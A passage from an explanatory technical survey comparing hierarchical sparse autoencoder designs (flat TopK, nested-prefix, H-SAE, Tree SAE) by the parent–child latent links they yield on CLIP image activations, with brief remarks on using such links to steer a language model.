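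To find parent–child links in SAEs that don't store them, Grandien and colleagues ran the trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for 500,000 images. They also tested a variant of Matryoshka training that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. This variant trains the SAE to reconstruct each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. The table gives averages over three training runs.

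| SAE | Latents with a link | Links | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 |
| Nested-prefix | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 |
| Nested numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 |

Having more links doesn't make a hierarchy better. H-SAE has the most linked latents because its architecture links all of them, but most of its children had no coherent meaning. Surprisingly, the nested-prefix SAE produced fewer links than the flat one, and its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. The flat SAE did well on this measure. Grandien and colleagues checked it on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, where the child was more specific in 94% of links.

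The settings may explain the nested-prefix SAE's poor result. Its shortest prefix had only 96 latents, which is likely to cause severe hedging, and Grandien and colleagues trained it without the usual loss for reducing dead latents. They found that most of its latents were abstract, which is expected if short prefixes favour mixtures of concepts. The result suggests that very short prefixes can be harmful, but it doesn't contradict the good results of nested-prefix training on language models.

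The variant that nests the number of active latents gave the most detailed trees. One has a latent for birds, with chickens below it, and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. Angels also appear among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another tree puts swimming pools and billiards under "pool", because CLIP learned from captions in which the two share a word. But around 1,700 of the variant's latents fired on many of the same images as a sibling, so some of the detail may be repetition.

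Links found after training can give a latent several parents. In the nested-prefix SAE on CLIP, the average child had about 1.8 parents, while Tree SAE and H-SAE allow only one. A researcher can also search again with a different threshold without retraining the SAE, but the hierarchy then depends on the threshold, the sample and the search method.

Tree SAE's list makes that search unnecessary, and its links passed the hierarchy test slightly more often than links found by masked cosine similarity in the same SAE. Cao and colleagues also show trees that are easy to follow, such as one in which a general latent has a branch for company names. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they are unlikely to be copies of one another. But the sparsity makes a low rate easier to reach, since the last level of the sparsest four-level SAE can have only two active latents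 on any token.

Explicit links could be more useful for steering a language model (changing its activations to alter its behaviour) than these small differences suggest. To remove everything about dogs from a nested-prefix SAE's reconstruction, someone would have to find the latents for all the breeds. In a Tree SAE, setting "dog" to zero before the gates act would also turn off every latent below it. Cao and colleagues didn't test this use, and wrong links would be more harmful in steering. If a latent for political words were below one for time words, removing references to time would also remove politics.
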